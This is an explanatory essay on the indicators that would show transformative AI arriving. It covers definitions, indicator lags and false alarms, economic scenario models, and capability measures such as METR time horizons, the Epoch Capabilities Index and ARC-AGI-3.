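# How observers in different sectors would recognize that transformative AI had arrived

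## What counts as arrival, and what makes a good indicator

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, by whatever means. Holden Karnofsky popularized the term in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, and economists and forecasters have since adopted it. Much of their writing is about when such AI might arrive. How anyone would know that it had arrived, or was arriving, is a separate question.

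No single observer would see the whole transformation. Researchers inside an AI company might notice their own projects finishing sooner. Grid operators would look at electricity demand from data centers, bond traders at interest rates, and payroll firms at which employers had stopped hiring. A national statistical office would publish a productivity figure some months later. Each of these is a possible indicator, meaning a regularly observable quantity or event whose value depends on whether the transformation is under way. To judge an indicator, an observer needs a definition of what it should indicate and some idea of how late and how unreliable it is.

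### Definitions of transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The loose one covers AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed one, which AI meets if it fits any of these descriptions:

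- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later gets the credit for such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

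Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the loose one too, but noted that neither strictly implies the other. The change he had in mind is easy to underestimate. Open Philanthropy later complained that most people misread the definition, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had made the phrase sound modest. Its staff charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

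The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a university research group, adds speed to the definition. In its *Transformation Tracker*, the lab checks economic data for signs of a technology-driven economic change that matches or exceeds the Industrial Revolution in importance while "unfolding in a vastly shorter time". A change of that size spread over 150 years would meet Karnofsky's loose definition but not this one.

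Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" for AI that drives growth in gross world product, the combined output of all countries, to roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), her colleague Davidson checked whether that definition was plausible, and defined "explosive growth" as growth above 30 percent a year. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30 percent, it would double every two or three years, as Davidson notes in his shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021).

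The 30 percent threshold is linked to the Industrial Revolution by a ratio. In the historical series that Davidson used, world growth first passed 0.3 percent a year around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so another tenfold rise would bring it to 30 percent. But the earlier rise took five centuries and ended at only 3 percent, so anyone applying the 30 percent threshold in 1850 would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

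Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define the threshold more carefully, requiring world output in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Suppose a catastrophe cuts output from a peak of 100 to 70, and the next year it recovers to 95. That 36 percent growth would pass a plain 30 percent test, but 95 is well short of the 130 their definition requires.

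*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a different threshold. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it requires total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by more labor or capital, to grow at a rate at least three to five times its historical average. That average is around 1 percent a year in the United States, so growth of 3 to 5 percent might be enough.

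Finally, some definitions depend only on what AI can do, regardless of what happens in the economy. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes systems advancing toward mastery of all the cognitive work that humans can perform. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, told contributors to a 2025 conference to assume what Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". This means millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

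Definitions that use a share of tasks can mislead because the tasks people do change over time. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a threshold of 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft of their agenda, object that people move on to new tasks as machines take over the old ones, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800. Karnofsky's definition avoids this problem because he fixed the list of tasks as of 2016.

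### Arrived and not yet, in the same month

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. The scenarios are meant for comparing expectations and have no probabilities attached. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output grows by 15 percent a year, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed.

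In December 2030 in that scenario, the US economy is on course to double in five years and the labor market is in upheaval. Korinek and colleagues say that AI has "transformative effects" in the scenario, and few people living through it would disagree. But transformative AI has not arrived by Davidson's threshold, because growth is half of what he requires, and that figure covers only the United States. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every other country kept growing at 3 percent, world output would grow by about 6 percent. Karnofsky's test of half of world wages is harder to apply. AI performs somewhat less than half of cognitive work in the scenario, but his test concerns what it *could* perform, and companies may well be using it for less than it can do.

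A capability definition can also date arrival earlier than economic statistics do. If a company trains a system that can do any cognitive job but keeps it in-house for a year, the capability definition dates arrival to the day training ended, even though no economic statistic has moved. For this reason, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, separate three stages: a capability exists, people deploy it widely, and society measurably changes. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

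Even with hindsight, historians cannot settle the date when a transformation arrived. Open Philanthropy noted in a footnote that by 1810 the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been essentially guaranteed, although most of it had yet to happen. Whether it had "arrived" by then depends largely on how the word is defined. It is easier for an observer to judge whether a process leading to a change of that size is under way, and which of RAND's stages it has reached.

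### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists who follow recessions sort indicators by timing. A leading indicator moves before the change it is meant to signal. Building permits, for example, tend to fall ahead of a downturn because builders apply for them before they build. A coincident indicator, such as industrial production, moves at the same time as the change. A lagging indicator moves afterward. The average time unemployed people have been out of work, for instance, often keeps rising well into a recovery.

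For AI, whether an indicator is leading or coincident depends on how arrival is defined. A test showing that a model can do a month of expert work is a coincident indicator if arrival is defined by capability, and a leading one if it is defined by 30 percent economic growth. People who disagree about whether some piece of evidence is "early" are sometimes using different definitions of arrival.

Leading indicators tend to depend on an expectation or on a causal chain that might break. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list financial markets among the possible early signals because prices reflect what investors expect, but investors have often been wrong about technology. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks direct measures of economic impact instead of "more leading, speculative indicators". These measures will be harder to dismiss, but they will show the change later.

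### Three kinds of delay

How late an indicator is depends on three delays, as well as on whether it leads or lags. Suppose a water pipe cracks under a house on January 1. For a month the crack only seeps, but from February it adds 8 percent to the household's water use. That month is the *effect delay*, the time until the cause changes the quantity. The water company bills quarterly, and the first bill that includes the leak comes in mid-April, a *publication delay* of two and a half months. The household's bills routinely vary by 10 percent, so the owner doesn't suspect a leak until October, when a third high bill in a row prompts a call to a plumber. Those last six months are the *detection delay*, the time until the change stands out from noise.

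Each delay has its own remedy. A smart meter would have shortened the publication delay but not the delay caused by the leak's slow start.

For AI, people argue most about the effect delay. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. They doubt that AI will take as long, since companies can distribute software almost instantly (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and capable AI might help with its own rollout. The effect delay can be negative for leading indicators, since share prices, for example, may move in anticipation of a change that has not happened.

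Publication delay depends on the release schedule. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics releases its labor productivity figures quarterly, as RAND notes in another paper, so a change that begins early in a quarter won't show up until the quarter has ended and the agency has calculated the results.

Detection delay is partly arithmetic. Say that a quarterly growth rate scatters around its average with a standard deviation of σ, and that AI raises the average by Δ. The average of n quarters scatters less, by σ/√n. For the rise to stand two standard deviations clear of the old average, an observer needs about

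n = (2σ/Δ)²

quarters of data. If σ is 2.5 percentage points and AI adds 1 point to growth, n is 25, or more than six years. If AI adds 5 points, one quarter is enough. (This assumes that quarters are independent of one another and that everyone agrees on the old average, so real cases are slower.) Because of the square, a transformation on Davidson's scale could hardly hide in the output figures once it reached them, while its modest early stage could hide there for years, and that stage is when a warning would be most useful.

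### False alarms, misses and revisions

A *false alarm* is a warning when nothing is happening, and a *miss* is the absence of a warning when something is. Lowering the threshold for a warning catches more real changes but also produces more false alarms, so where to set it depends on how much harm each error does. Korinek argued for acting early in the announcement of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), when sixteen Nobel laureates joined a call to prepare for AI's economic effects. He said that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt, that AI may give them only a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". If he is right about the speed, misses do more harm than false alarms. The case for a low threshold is weaker for policies that are expensive and hard to undo, because acting on a false alarm then does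 real damage.

*Data revision* adds to both kinds of error. Statistical offices publish a first estimate before all the survey returns and tax records are in, then correct it, sometimes more than once and sometimes years later. A revision can shrink an apparent surge in productivity or reveal one in a year that first looked ordinary. An analyst can wait for the revised number, but that means a longer publication delay.

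### How much one signal should change a belief

The *likelihood ratio* combines hits and false alarms by measuring how many times more probable an observation is if the transformation is under way than if it is not. If a signal appears 60 percent of the time when the transformation is under way and 20 percent of the time when it is not, its ratio is 60/20, or 3.

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the transformation is under way. In 1,000 situations that look the same to this observer, it is under way in 100, and the signal appears in 60 of those. The signal also appears in 180 of the other 900. The transformation is therefore under way in 60 of the 240 situations where the signal appears, so an observer who sees the signal should raise the estimate to 25 percent. The calculation is shorter in odds, since 1 to 9 multiplied by 3 is 3 to 9.

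If a signal is three times as likely when transformative AI has arrived as when it hasn't, an observer who starts with a belief of 10 percent would reach only 25 percent after seeing it. Three quarters of the alarms would still be false, because cases without arrival are so much more common. An observer who started at 50 percent would reach 75 percent.

The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the signal does not appear, the observer is in one of the 40 situations where the transformation is under way or the 720 where it is not, and the belief should fall from 10 percent to about 5. Two signals with the same ratio can differ in how much their absence should change the belief. A signal that appears 6 percent of the time if the transformation is under way and 2 percent if it is not also has a ratio of 3. Seeing it also raises the belief from 10 percent to 25, but not seeing it lowers the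 belief only to 9.6. Rare, dramatic events probably behave like this, so a year without one should offer little reassurance. Combining several signals takes more care, since they often share a cause.

This requires knowing both percentages. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate, because there are many past years without a transformation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab fits a statistical model to each of its series, mostly on data from 1997 to 2019, and simulates what the series would do if it stayed around its 2010 level. It reports "strong evidence" only when the real figure is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations. A series that behaved like the simulations would reach that threshold by chance about one time in twenty, but one that simply kept climbing, as it had since long before modern AI, could reach it much more often. The Lab chose this design because it wants to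 count a persistent trend as evidence, and the false-alarm rate for such series is therefore higher than 5 percent.

There is no such record for estimating the other percentage, which is how often the signal would appear if the transformation were under way. The last change of this size came before governments kept national accounts, so the estimate has to come from economic theory or someone's judgment.

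## What economic models say the data would show

Economic models offer one way to estimate that missing percentage. Which number changes first differs between models because their assumptions differ, and an observer can check some of those assumptions.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize for his work on climate and growth, asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) what the statistics would look like if computing were about to make growth accelerate without limit. His answer depends on substitution. If firms can easily use computing in place of workers and other conventional inputs, cheap computing lets output outrun the supply of everything else. If they can't, the inputs that computers do not replace hold growth back, however cheap computing gets. Easy substitution would leave traces in ordinary data.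 In paraphrase, his tests look for six of them:

- Productivity growth speeds up, because a fixed workforce no longer limits output.
- Capital's share of national income rises. When machines substitute easily for labor, a fall in their price leads firms to buy so many more that total spending on machines goes up.
- The capital stock grows faster than output, since firms can keep adding machines without running short of people to use them.
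- Computers and software make up a growing part of the capital stock, because that is where prices fall fastest.
- The price of capital goods in general falls faster and faster relative to other prices, as cheap computing spreads into the machines that contain it.
- Real wages grow faster. Each worker has far more capital to work with, so wages can climb even while labor's share of income shrinks.

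Nordhaus concluded from the evidence he had that the singularity was not near.

The ratio of capital to output is the hardest of these measures to interpret, and an observer could learn little from its direction alone. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, whose tracker applies three of Nordhaus's tests, treats it as something transformative AI could push either way. The ratio rises if firms hand work to machines, because the same output then takes more capital and less labor. It falls if output grows faster than firms can add capital. On a steady growth path, the ratio equals investment's share of output divided by the sum of the growth and depreciation rates. With growth of 2 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and investment of 24.5 percent of output, it is 24.5/7, or 3.5. If growth rose to 30 percent and investment's share stayed the same, the ratio would drop to 24.5/35, or 0.7. That share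 would surely rise in such an economy, so the ratio would fall by less and might not fall at all.

### A model built from tasks

The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026, through a research institute at Anthropic, come from a model that divides work into tasks and each task into *instances*. Reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one contract is an instance. Either a worker or capital, which includes AI, performs each instance, depending on which costs less. Firms can use AI on some instances of a task and not on others.

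In the model, tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If one task gets 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, firms buy only about 5 percent more of it, so they spend less on it in total. For example, if software drafts contracts for almost nothing, clients still need someone to negotiate them, and negotiators become the scarce input. As AI makes a task cheaper, that task's share of spending shrinks, which slows the whole economy's response. Published estimates of this elasticity range from below one to above one, so 0.5 is an assumption, and a higher number would bring the model closer to the scenario Nordhaus was testing for.

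Five inputs describe AI in each scenario:

| Input, 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each such instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

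Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work instances that AI performs, which is 4, 12 and 30 percent. The effect on total factor productivity is then roughly

0.6 × (share of tasks) × (share of instances) × (gain per instance),

where 0.6 is labor's share of income and the gain is in logarithms. For the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent by 2030. It makes no difference to this sum whether AI replaces workers or helps them. That matters for who receives the gain.

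When AI replaces a worker on one instance of a task, the whole wage for that instance goes to capital, even if the saving is small. This raises demand for capital and its return. How much the return rises depends on how quickly investors can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent.

The last part of the model covers people who lose their jobs. It sorts occupations into two groups and assumes that AI affects only the cognitive group, which includes management, professional, sales and office jobs and makes up 62 percent of US employment. When firms want fewer cognitive workers, they first leave vacancies unfilled. About 0.6 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs in a normal month, so firms lay people off only when they need to cut jobs faster than that. Those people can look for work in the other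 group, but in the modest scenario their search there is only 17 percent as effective as in their own field, a figure that matches past job changes. In the extreme scenario it is 4 percent as effective. The rise in unemployment equals the number of displaced cognitive workers who have not yet found jobs in the other group.

### Three economies in 2030

For the start of 2030, Korinek and colleagues report these results:

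| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Total factor productivity growth, percent a year | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Labor share, percent of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Cognitive wages, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other wages, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
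| Capital stock, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

The substantial scenario is hard to classify. Growth of 5.4 percent would exceed the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The labor share would fall almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. But total factor productivity growth, at 2.3 percent, would still be below the threshold that Brynjolfsson and colleagues set, which is three to five times the normal rate.

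The capital-to-output ratio rises in all three scenarios, from 3.5 to about 4.1 in the extreme one. But Korinek and colleagues leave out any improvement in the work that machines already did before 2024. If AI made existing factories and power plants much more productive, output could rise with less new capital, and the ratio would rise less or even fall.

The results for wages and unemployment are the most sensitive to assumptions. In the extreme scenario, the gap between cognitive wages and the level that would give everyone a job halves each year. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive pay would end up 42 percent below its no-AI path and cognitive unemployment would be only 2.6 percent. If the gap took seven years to halve, pay for those still working would be 2.8 percent above that path and unemployment would be 24 percent. Someone who watched only wages or only unemployment could therefore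 miss the change completely.

Wages depend just as much on the supply of capital. If investors add capital more slowly, so that a 1 percent higher rental price brings only 1 percent more of it, the average wage in the extreme scenario falls 9 percent below the no-AI path instead of rising 10 percent above it. Nordhaus's wage test can therefore go unmet during a transformation.

### Why quiet data prove little before 2028

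All three scenarios begin from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected about 14 percent of the economy's tasks and firms used it on about 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. Firms were therefore using AI for about 1.4 percent of all work. By the productivity formula, this has raised the level of productivity by between 0.25 and 0.4 percent since 2024, depending on the gain per instance, which is too little for any statistical office to distinguish from noise.

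Productivity in the modest and extreme scenarios stays close for a while, even when AI is about to transform the economy. Running the formula month by month with the same inputs puts productivity at the start of 2027 0.3 percent above the no-AI path in the modest scenario and 0.8 percent above it in the extreme one. The figures are 0.4 and 2.7 percent at the start of 2028, and 0.7 and 13.4 percent at the start of 2030. More than four fifths of the 2030 gap between the two scenarios opens after 2027. Korinek and colleagues also find that almost all of the divergence comes after that year, and say that nobody can yet rule out any of the three scenarios.

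The muted labor market effects so far could mean that AI's effects will stay modest or that the economy is at the very beginning of something extreme. Calm figures in 2026 are about equally likely in either case, so they should hardly change anyone's belief about which is true.

This excuse will not hold indefinitely. On the extreme path, AI adds nearly 2 percentage points to productivity growth in 2027, roughly tripling the normal rate. If the 2027 figures are ordinary after publication and revision, that path will have lost much of its support, although a similar path starting two years later would still fit the data.

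Economists who read a draft of the paper raised objections, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion page to the paper, lists several that remain open. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. Several wanted it made clearer that the model leaves out the extra demand from building data centers. This omission complicates comparisons between real GDP and the model's paths, because a construction boom can raise growth before AI has done much work and make an economy on the modest path look like one on a faster path.

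### When research feeds on itself

More than one reviewer also said that Korinek and colleagues may be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. In their model, AI helps research only by growing the economy and, with it, the research budget. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, because better ideas do not make AI more capable in the model, where they set the gains per task by hand.

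Other models close that loop, including a 2026 model by Korinek, Davidson, Halperin and Houlden in which AI research accelerates explosively. Whether such a loop keeps accelerating depends on how much new knowledge a given increase in research produces. Korinek and colleagues use a long-run figure of 0.35, meaning that 10 percent more research eventually yields 3.5 percent more ideas. Suppose AI does the research, and 3.5 percent more ideas make it 3.5 percent more productive at doing so. The next round then yields about 1.2 percent more ideas, the one after that 0.4 percent, and the total settles at a little over 5 percent. If the figure were above 1, each round would be larger than the last, and progress would keep accelerating until something else ran short.

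The 0.35 figure is an average for research across the whole economy. Research on AI software might respond better to extra effort, and improvements in one field can help another, so a low average doesn't rule out a strong loop. If the loop is strong, the pace of improvement picks up first inside AI companies, so observers should look there. This could happen while AI performs only a few percent of the economy's work and every series in the tables above looks normal.

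### When agents must learn to work together

The model by Korinek and colleagues has no companies. AI takes over an instance of a task as soon as it can do it more cheaply, and nobody has to fit the tasks together. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue instead that the competitors in a market are organizations, so comparing one AI with one person reveals little about the economy. Imas and Koh work on economics at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded.

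The working paper *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two thresholds. The *competence* threshold concerns individual skills such as coding and mathematics, and the *coordination* threshold concerns how well AI agents work together. The paper models coordination only through how a company's productivity changes as its workforce grows. Companies normally stop growing when organizing another employee costs more than buying the same work from outside. AI that coordinates well could remove that limit.

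A Chinese news report, 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), describes the experiment behind the argument, in which researchers tested 100 people in six areas, including mathematics, science and culture. A person's score in one area barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs. Copies of one AI model have the same strengths and gaps, so a company gains much less by adding them. In the researchers' model, an AI-only company works best with only about seven copies.

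Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. Once AI matches an average person, a company can pay less for a specialist's skill because AI can supply some of it, but it still needs people to coordinate the work. According to 新智元, specialists' pay falls by about 30 percent with no layoffs, and coordinators who scored poorly on individual skills become the best-paid people. If AI then crosses the coordination threshold, a single AI-only company could take over an entire market.

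The experiment supports the premise that human skills are uneven, at least for 100 people taking tests. It provides much less evidence about how companies of AI agents would perform. The model relies on assumptions for that, but they can be checked. If Imas, Koh and Legg are right, very high scores on tests of single agents should not shrink payrolls, and pay differences between specialists and their less skilled colleagues should narrow. On their account, a rise in the number of agents that can usefully work on one job would be more alarming than high scores.

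### When output follows compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to an economy in the long run if AI can do every kind of useful work, given enough computing power. He divides work into *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, which need not. Energy production and logistics are likely bottlenecks, while live performance may be supplementary. As computing power grows, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and people might keep some of the supplementary work.

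If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everything that people do, and A converts compute into output. Labor and compute now add together, where previously the economy needed both. So output can grow as fast as compute does, even with a fixed population. A worker earns the value of the compute that it would take to replace them, and labor's share of income is H/(Q + H), which goes to zero as Q grows.

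Restrepo's own figures suggest that the labor share could collapse many years after the invention of such AI. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10²⁵, or 80,000 times the capacity of those computers, so compute would need to double about 16 times to match them. An efficient program may need far less compute than a brain, so the number of doublings needed could be much smaller.

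How pay changes during the transition depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If compute is scarce, companies first automate the tasks that are cheapest to automate, and pay in each occupation changes smoothly. If compute is plentiful but algorithms are scarce, companies automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and pay in that occupation can drop overnight. Sudden drops in pay in one occupation after another would therefore suggest that a lack of compute is not holding AI back.

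Restrepo's results differ from those of Korinek and colleagues because the model treats compute and labor as the only scarce inputs and takes the growth of compute as given. Under the first assumption, total wages never fall below their level before AI, since workers could in principle withdraw and carry on producing as they used to. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if people and AI also compete for something like land. Under the second assumption, there is no runaway growth unless compute itself takes off. If AI does science as well, output grows faster than compute, about a third faster if ideas get harder to find at the rate Korinek and colleagues assume.

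### When machines build machines

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast that growth could be. The paper uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to work out how fast the whole system could copy itself if robots replaced all the workers and industry reinvested everything it made. Binder finds that physical output would double about once a year. Doubling would still take well under two years with construction delays, and it would take 20 months if half the output went to consumption.

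The calculation does not depend on new science. Today's economy consumes about four fifths of what it makes, because extra factories are no use without people to staff them. Robots remove that limit, and they are cheap compared with wages. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour saves about $5,000 a week, so it pays for itself in about six weeks.

All of this assumes that AI able to do any remote job can also operate a robot. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does no physical work before 2030, which is largely why their scenarios end there. These different assumptions explain why the two accounts differ so much in speed. Binder allows that some tasks may be hard to automate, but argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could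 do that one. This assumes that people can change occupations easily, but Korinek and colleagues found that difficulty in doing so caused most of the pain in their extreme scenario.

In Binder's account, prices of physical goods would at first rise rather than fall, because investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in manufacturing for a while. Total production would take several years to double and electricity generation about four years, while robot output would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units. Binder measures physical output instead of GDP, which could be a poor guide throughout because machines that build machines would make goods so cheap that price-based measures lose their meaning.

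Higher machinery prices and busy factories are weak evidence of transformative AI on their own, because any investment boom produces them, and data center construction is already such a boom. A jump in the number of working robots would be much harder to explain without AI that can run them.

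## Capability tests and solved research problems

If AI is starting to accelerate AI research, the people who test AI models should notice long before statistical offices do. Some of them give models tasks of known difficulty and track the results over time. Others, such as mathematicians, notice when a model solves a problem they had been unable to solve.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known chart of AI capability. It plots each model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Staff collect self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They hire professionals with an average of about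 five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times. They run the model on each task six times.

Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline. Written in terms of odds, the curve is

odds of success = (h/t)^α,

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and α is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, or 50 percent. If α is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the odds are 4 to 1 on a one-hour task (80 percent) and 1 to 2 on an eight-hour task (33 percent).

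A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do an employee's daily work. The people METR hires start each task with as little context as a new freelancer, while an employee knows the project and its history. Real jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

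### From one hour to 27

The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of November 20, found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original chart, which covered 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. The recent figures agree only roughly, since the rise from one hour to 27 would take 17 months at the faster rate and it took 20, but the two measurements come from different tasks.

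Changing the test tasks can change the estimated trend even if the models stay the same. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, using mostly the same models. The estimated horizon rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4. Times for the longest tasks were the least certain, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set. Replacing the set would take a lot of skilled work, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours.

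A single estimate is also imprecise. In January, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. That interval spans about two doublings, or more than seven months of progress at the current rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that the trend is more reliable than any single estimate. Errors as large as the normal variation between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that grows with task length would change the rate. METR might have made such an error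 if its strongest people attempted its hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

Companies can distort the chart too, perhaps without meaning to. According to *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025, and their topics were public. A company that trained a model heavily on those topics could lengthen the model's time horizon without improving it much on other topics.

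The publication delay is short compared with that of economic data. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. METR skips some models and publishes time horizons only for models that are already public, so its chart leaves out models that companies keep in-house.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests, or *benchmarks*, into one number. It cannot simply average the scores, because most models have taken only some of the tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a critique of such scales, explains what Epoch does instead. It estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores through the formula

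score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. With α at 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. A model one unit below that scores 27 percent, and a model two units above it scores 88 percent. Epoch fits the formula to about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, then converts the results to a convenient scale. The choice of scale is arbitrary: GPT-5 stood at 2.7 on an early version and stands at 150 on the current one.

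In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied the record within days. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 5-point increase equaled about four months of normal progress. GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025, and a rise of 14 points a year from there would have reached about 167 by November 2026. By this rough calculation, the best models were almost half a year ahead of the trend.

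### A test that lasted eight months

A test can distinguish between models only while their scores fall between zero and full marks. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored below 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent, a result that ARC Prize verified.

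Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A setup is the software that shows the model each situation and passes back its moves, and it can also help the model keep track of what it has learned. In the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent. The standard setup is the right one for comparing models or tracking progress, because only the model changes. The adapted setup gives a better idea of what a company could get out of Astra after building tools around it. Part of the rise from under 1 percent in March to 100 percent in November therefore came from better software, not a better model.

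Standard scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent in eight months. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test from the same foundation, rose more slowly, from 3 percent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8 percent for Astra 18 months later. When every model scores near zero, a test cannot measure progress that will soon matter, and when scores are near full marks, fast progress looks like a plateau. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI-3 could have mistaken steady improvement for a sudden arrival.

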